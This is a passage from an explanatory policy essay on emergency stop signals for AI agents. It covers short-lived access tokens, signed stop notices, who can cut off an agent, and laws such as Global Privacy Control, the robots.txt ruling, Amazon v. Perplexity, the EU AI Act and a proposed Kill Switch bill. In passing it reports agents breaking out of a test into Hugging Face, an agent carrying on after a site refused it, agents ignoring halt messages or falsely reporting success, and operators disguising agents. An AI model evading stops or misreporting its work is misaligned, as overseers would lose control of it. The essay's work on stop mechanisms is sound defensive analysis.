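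Shorter-lived certificates also reduce dependence on revocation. Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, offers certificates that last about six days. A thief can use a stolen one for a week at most, even if no browser receives notice of the theft.

### Who should hold the default

Like the attacker, a harmful agent or its operator can prevent the check for a stop signal. If the agent is allowed to continue whenever it receives no signal, it can avoid stopping by not reading the notice. A machine that the agent needs and can't control, such as the server that accepts its commands, should therefore refuse it by default.

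Short-lived permission is one way to arrange this. Suppose a database accepts an agent's commands only if they include an access token, a temporary pass, and nobody can cancel a token before it expires. With one-hour tokens, an agent that lost permission at a random moment would keep its access for another 30 minutes on average, enough for 180 more actions at one every ten seconds. With five-minute tokens, the average would be 15 actions. The token service would stop issuing new tokens, so nobody would need to deliver a message to the agent.

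The drawback is that legitimate agents also stop if the service that issues tokens breaks down. The same problem led browsers to treat a missing response as permission. Such stoppages may be acceptable for payments or deletions, but hardly for reading a public page.

Somebody also has to set up default blocking before an emergency, because most sites will lack a protection that each owner has to find and switch on. Liu and colleagues found that 75% of surveyed artists who learned about robots.txt wanted to disallow AI crawlers. Squarespace offers a single button for this, yet only 17% of 293 artists' sites hosted there had turned it on. Of the popular Cloudflare sites whose settings the researchers could determine, 5.7% had enabled the AI blocker.

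Central defaults reach more sites but give power to whoever sets them. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* objects that one-click blocking relies on a single company's private network instead of open standards. This worry is reasonable because an error or a commercial decision at Cloudflare can affect a large part of the web at once. For an emergency stop, sites could keep control of their own servers and use a shared format, so no single company would have to approve each refusal.

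### A stop notice that others can enforce

To stop an agent beyond its own server, a site needs help from the agent's operator, the company that hosts it or the company that supplies its model. These companies would need a notice that they could verify and act on. Here is an illustrative one from a records service under attack:

```
notice: 0417
from: records.example
to: ExampleAgent's operator, host and model provider
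agent: requests signed with key Xq3...
stop: all changes to records.example
safe-state: undo unfinished changes
reason: suspected compromise
issued: 12:00 UTC
expires: 18:00 UTC
receipt-by: 12:05 UTC
signature: mB7t...
```

Munirathinam's Recuse Signal already has fields for a label, scope, reason and expiry. Here, records.example signs the notice, and the host downloads the site's public key to check that the site sent it and that nobody has widened its scope. ExampleAgent's signature works the same way in the opposite direction.

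The scope covers only records.example, where the sender clearly has authority, so the host can act without deciding whether the agent's whole task is harmful.

The expiry time ends a mistaken notice even if everybody forgets about it. If the danger continues after 18:00, the sender has to renew its request to the other companies. The block on the sender's own server doesn't need an expiry time.

Each recipient would send back a signed receipt stating when it received the notice, what it cut off and what might still be running. If the operator's receipt had not arrived by 12:05, the sender could press the host to act without the operator. The system that withdrew the access should issue the receipt, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

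A public log of stop notices could discourage abuse by letting outsiders notice a retailer that kept stopping its rivals' agents. Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency* suggests publishing bots' identities in logs that reveal tampering, as Certificate Transparency does for certificates, and stop notices could be logged in a similar way. Senders might have to delay some entries, since a notice could reveal a weakness that other attackers would exploit.

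The sender also has to know whom to contact. Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* calls on operators to disclose the legal entity responsible for each bot and a contact for reporting abuse. If an agent gives no name, the sender can usually use its network address to find at least its hosting company or internet provider.

### Which agents each cutoff reaches

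Several parties could act on such a notice, and each would reach different agents:

| Party | What it can cut off | Agents it reaches | Agents it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site or CDN | Requests to that site | Any agent it recognises, including one on a copied model | Agents that pass as people, and work on other sites |
| Issuer of a credential | A password, key or token | Any agent that depends on that credential | Agents using public pages or other stolen credentials |
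| Hosting company | A rented machine or its connection | Agents on its machines, whatever model they use | Agents on private hardware or at another host |
| Model provider | Further answers from the model | Agents that call its servers, even from a user's browser | Agents running open-weight models elsewhere, and commands already under way |
| Browser maker | A built-in agent or an extension | Agents that depend on a feature it can disable | Modified browsers and programs outside the browser |

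Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and the model's provider can't stop a copy that runs on someone else's machine. If that machine is rented, the hosting company can shut it down, but the operator may have another copy elsewhere. If the machine is in someone's home, only the internet provider has comparable power, and using it would disconnect the whole household.

The best option is then to revoke the agent's credentials. Suppose an agent on a home computer is deleting records with a stolen database password. The database's owner can cancel the password in seconds without knowing where the agent runs or which model it uses. This stops the deletions unless the agent has already created another account. The agent can still attack other services, so the owner would also have to warn them.

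An agent inside a user's own browser is hard to block separately from the user because it may share their logged-in session. Ending the session stops both, and the agent may resume once the user logs in again. Requiring a fresh confirmation on a separate device before a payment or deletion would help, because the agent couldn't supply it from the browser alone.

The model provider is in a better position here if the agent depends on its servers, because it can stop answering the agent while the person continues to use the browser. The makers of Chrome and Firefox can already disable malicious extensions remotely, so they could also distribute stop notices for agents, much as they distribute lists of revoked certificates. But a user can install a different browser, and a model that runs entirely on the user's computer doesn't depend on a provider's servers.

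None of these parties can act quickly on a notice that describes an agent too vaguely. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had broken in. A signed notice with the times and network addresses of the intrusion, sent to several model providers and hosts, might have reached OpenAI before its own four-day search ended. The notice would have helped only if someone at OpenAI could promptly match those details to a running test and had the authority to shut it down.

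## Law as backing for a stop signal

A company that receives a stop notice about an agent on its machines can usually ignore it without breaking any law. Lawmakers could require companies to obey such notices without changing the format. Something similar has happened with the privacy signals that browsers send to websites. Sites could ignore the first one, Do Not Track, but California law makes its successor, Global Privacy Control, binding.

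### From Do Not Track to Global Privacy Control

A browser sends either signal by adding one line to each web request:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Do Not Track, which the major browsers adopted from about 2011, let users ask sites not to track them, but browser makers, advertisers and privacy groups spent years arguing over what counted as tracking. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in 2012, advertisers objected that it no longer reflected anyone's choice. A California law that took effect in 2014 required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but they could comply by disclosing that they ignored it. The standards group working on the signal closed in 2019, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

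Visitors use the Global Privacy Control signal to tell a site not to sell their personal information or share it for targeted advertising. The California Consumer Privacy Act already gave residents a right to refuse both, and the state's regulations treat the signal as a valid way to use that right. A site covered by the act that ignores the signal breaks the law, just as if it had ignored a written request.

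California has two enforcers, the attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency. Their settlements over the signal include these:

| Company | Date | Penalty | Alleged failure involving the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Did not process it |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not recognise it |
| Disney | Early 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied it only to the device that sent it |
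| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.10 million | Did not honour opt-out signals |

Each case also involved other alleged violations, so none of these amounts is a penalty for ignoring the signal alone. Tractor Supply, for example, had an opt-out form that didn't stop the advertising trackers on its site, according to RiskTemplate (2026). Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026) puts the state's total privacy penalties for that quarter at more than $4.22 million. These are modest sums for a company the size of Disney, but the settlements also require companies to change their practices.

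Enforcement works partly because a regulator can visit a site and see whether it complies. In Bloomberg Government's *California Pushes Companies to Bolster Data Sharing Opt Outs*, the privacy officer Daniel Meyerson calls the signal "an easy check". California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep for violators in September 2025. Alston & Bird (2026) report that the California agency voted unanimously in August 2026 to start formal rulemaking that would name Global Privacy Control in its regulations as an example of a valid signal.

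A stop signal would be harder to enforce than a browser's privacy signal. The browser sends its signal to a business with a fixed address and a known owner, but a website would send a stop signal to a visitor whose operator it may be unable to identify. A mistaken stop signal could also do more harm, because an agent may abandon work it is doing for a hospital, while a site that receives a privacy signal by mistake only loses some advertising income.

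The Disney case offers a precedent on scope. Koley Jessen's *Lessons for Businesses From 2026's First California Privacy Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that a business must apply the signal to its whole relationship with a customer it recognises, even if only one of the customer's devices sent it. A law on stop signals could likewise make an operator halt every sub-agent on the job, not only the process that read the message.

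### Robots.txt as a "keep off the grass" sign

American law has not given robots.txt comparable force. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other online media, sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models. One of its claims relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure and that OpenAI had circumvented it.

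Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor must apply information, a process or a treatment to get past it. A password qualifies because the server withholds the page until the visitor supplies it. A crawler that ignores robots.txt gets the page without any extra step. MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) quotes Stein comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) also refused to let Ziff Davis add allegations about how OpenAI and the wider industry understood robots.txt.

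Stein decided only that disregarding robots.txt is not circumvention in itself. The ruling doesn't give AI companies permission to copy pages covered by a "Disallow" line, and claims that OpenAI contributed to copyright infringement and removed copyright information survived. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) notes that plaintiffs are advancing the same novel theory in several cases, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges.

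A stop signal made only of text would probably fail the same test, since an agent can disregard it just as easily. A login or an access token might pass, but this part of the DMCA protects copyrighted works, so it would be ill-suited to stopping an agent that was deleting customer records.

### An agent that carried on after a refusal

Amazon refused Perplexity permission directly instead of relying on robots.txt. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon also tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist demand. It sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar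 California law.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant off Amazon while the case continued. According to Search Engine Journal, she treated the shopper's consent and Amazon's permission as separate requirements, so Comet still needed Amazon's permission even when a customer had given it their Amazon password.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the store, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon's refusal to Perplexity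 did not establish a violation by Perplexity.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges regarded the assistant as a tool because the statute applies to people and organisations. They were also reluctant to read a criminal law in a way that could criminalise ordinary users of agents.

This is a serious problem for stop signals in the United States. Even if a site clearly refuses access to the company behind an agent, a court can find that the company was never the visitor under this statute. The Ninth Circuit limited its holding to access under the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law. It also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. A site could therefore require in its terms that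 customers' agents obey stop signals. But its remedy would be against the customer, who may not have known that the agent received a signal.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents entering their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software trade association supported the petition, saying that nobody could now tell when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

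The case continues on an amended complaint. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The appeals court relied on how Comet connects from a user's computer, so a court could reach a different answer about who is visiting the site for a version that connects differently.

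### European duties about content

In the European Union, a machine-readable signal can determine whether copying is lawful. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Rights holders can withdraw that permission by expressly reserving their rights. For online content, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to do this.

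Suppose a German newspaper uses robots.txt to disallow AI training crawlers. A company that then copies the articles for a commercial model can't rely on the mining exception. Unless the company has a licence or some other legal basis, the newspaper can sue it for infringement. But the directive doesn't prescribe a format for opting out, so the company might argue that the newspaper's file was too vague or named the wrong crawlers.

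The EU AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the code of practice for such models commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309, when they collect training data. The code is voluntary, but Perez notes that the European Commission must take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

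The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model. It can also require the provider to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules make robots.txt much more than a request, but only for the collection and use of content. Suppose an agent gets into the same newspaper's publishing system and begins deleting articles. The reservation in robots.txt doesn't oblige anyone to halt the agent, because it isn't mining text and the code's robots.txt commitment covers only crawlers that collect training data. The newspaper could still go to the police, and the Commission might eventually restrict the model.

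### Which laws require a stop?

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven:

| Instrument | What has to stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in use, or a product's availability on the market | The business using the system; public authorities for market measures |
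| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | An AI service, if lives or bodies are in imminent danger | The head of any central government agency |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A breach of safety duties, which may mean withdrawing the system | The science minister, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | A system involved in a serious incident | Its developer or provider, or a state agency |
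| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Illegal content, and the service itself in serious cases | The provider, then regulators |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Some functions or the whole service, after a major security threat | The provider, then regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Use of a system that a licensee has altered so that it can't label its output | The provider, which must revoke the licence within 96 hours |

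Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law target a system in operation. The others suspend a service or a particular use. None of the seven gives a website owner the power to stop a visiting agent.

The figure of seven in 40 understates how common this kind of law is, because 13 of the 40 instruments are American state laws on companion chatbots and another 12 are international texts, technical standards, and company policies or commitments. Of the other 15, seven, or nearly half, have a binding requirement. Perez's more important finding is that even these seven do not fully explain how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve.

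Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure that the people overseeing the system can use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Many shopping and coding agents would therefore fall outside the rule. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

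Where Article 14 applies, no public authority may press the stop button. The business using the system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the business depends on the provider's instructions and may have no independent way to discover the risk. The duty can also move to a company with less control, because a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system legally becomes its provider, even if another company still runs the underlying model.

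Market authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Recall can include disabling a system already in use. The company has at most 15 working days, or three weeks, to comply. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 180,000 actions in that time.

American states have mostly required developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the official who receives the report the power to interrupt the model.

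The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut the system down. Its initial definitions cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

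The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition excludes incidents during "structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited that breach in support of the bill, but OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered them, and the government could answer that agents on the open internet were no longer in a structured test. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

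The bill would not give websites a stop signal of their own. Under it, Hugging Face could only have reported the intrusion and hoped officials identified the right company. By October the bill had one cosponsor and was before a subcommittee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### What a duty to honour a stop signal would have to define

The imaginary records service records.example sent three companies a signed notice asking them to stop ExampleAgent from changing its records. At present, the notice is only a request. To make it binding, a law would first have to name the person or company that must obey, and the Amazon case shows what happens if it doesn't. A statute could give the duty to whoever runs the agent's software or supplies its instructions, even if the requests come from a user's computer.

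**Who may issue a signal.** The law could let a system's owner issue a notice this narrow, but an order to shut ExampleAgent down everywhere would have to come from a public authority. Perez proposes letting an agency order hosting companies, model providers and similar businesses to interrupt an activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would have to identify the activity, give reasons and limit disruption to other users.

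**Proof of receipt.** ExampleAgent's operator might truthfully say that none of its staff saw the notice. In Munirathinam's tests, two models never mentioned a halt that appeared in their command output. If the law required proof that somebody had understood a signal, operators would have a reason not to look for signals. A better rule would count a signal as received when it reaches the agent's software in the standard format or reaches the operator's published contact address. The site would keep its server log as evidence, and a signed receipt would settle most disputes.

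Existing compliance deadlines suit companies better than software. California allows 96 hours for revoking a licence, during which an agent acting every ten seconds could take 34,560 actions. The Kill Switch bill sets no fixed deadline, and requires a company only to preserve the model and its records, notify users and confirm the stop "as soon as practicable". A workable law would probably need two time limits. The agent's software would have to block new actions on the site as soon as it received the signal, except those needed to reach a safe state. The operator might then have 15 minutes to find and stop any sub-agents.

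**Liability for false stops.** A retailer that uses stop signals to drive away a rival's agents should have to pay for the losses it causes, but compensation alone may not deter it. Suppose each false stop earns the retailer $2,000 in diverted sales and costs the operator $10,000, and operators prove one case in ten. The retailer would then pay an average of $1,000 per false stop and keep the other $1,000 as profit. The penalty for a proven case would have to exceed $20,000 for false stops to lose the retailer money on average.

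A stop law should not make senders liable for honest mistakes, because a small site under attack won't send a signal if an error could bankrupt it. It could follow the DMCA's procedure for removing copied material from websites, which makes the sender of a notice liable for knowingly misrepresenting that material infringes copyright, but not for an honest mistake. The law would also have to protect an operator that obeys a signal in good faith, since its customer might otherwise sue over the unfinished job.

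**Conditions for resuming.** The notice from records.example expires after six hours, and a law could make orders expire after a similar period unless the sender showed that the danger continued. Perez would also require each public order to specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. The Kill Switch bill does neither. It gives a company 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.

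California's PAUSE Act, which did not pass, had a more precise rule for one kind of stop. If a user of a companion chatbot gave two credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. But the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator. If an agent had attacked somebody else's system, the victim or a public body ought to have a say in that decision.

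### The case against a legal duty

Site owners would probably abuse legal backing for a stop signal. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, accepts that owners need some legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but he expects them to "overclaim any legally backed prerogative they have". He also worries that if every site could set legally binding barriers, ordinary users might face large liabilities for not checking whether each service they visited allowed their software.

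A legal duty to obey stop signals could also harm competition. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit said keeping Perplexity's assistant off Amazon "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". A duty limited to emergencies would do less harm, but someone would have to decide what counts as one. If sites could decide for themselves, Amazon could call Perplexity's assistant a security risk, as it once did with a coupon extension. Leaving the decision to a court would avoid that problem, but the ruling may come too late for the stop to help.

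A wrongful stop can also affect more than the agent it targets. TechRepublic says the Kill Switch bill has raised concerns about business continuity, since many companies may depend on the model that the government shuts down. Under the bill, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules on shutdown capability. But the section on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident, and doesn't mention infrastructure.

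A legal duty to obey stop signals would give operators another reason to disguise their agents, because the duty would be easier to enforce against an agent that gave its true name. The law could also require agents to identify themselves, but that would be hard to enforce against an anonymous operator or one in another country, and criminals would ignore both rules.

These objections are strongest against a broad duty to obey any instruction from any site, and weaker against a duty to stop changing or deleting data on the sender's own system for a few hours, with a penalty for deliberate misuse. The narrower duty wouldn't reach operators who hide, but it would give known companies a legal reason to build the check before an emergency.

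Lawmakers could also start by requiring operators to state publicly whether their agents honour stop signals and how quickly. California took this approach with Do Not Track. Do Not Track failed despite the disclosure law, and an operator could comply with a similar law by stating that its agents ignore every signal. But a company that promised to stop and then didn't could face a claim for deceiving its customers, and business customers could refuse to buy agents from operators that make no promise.
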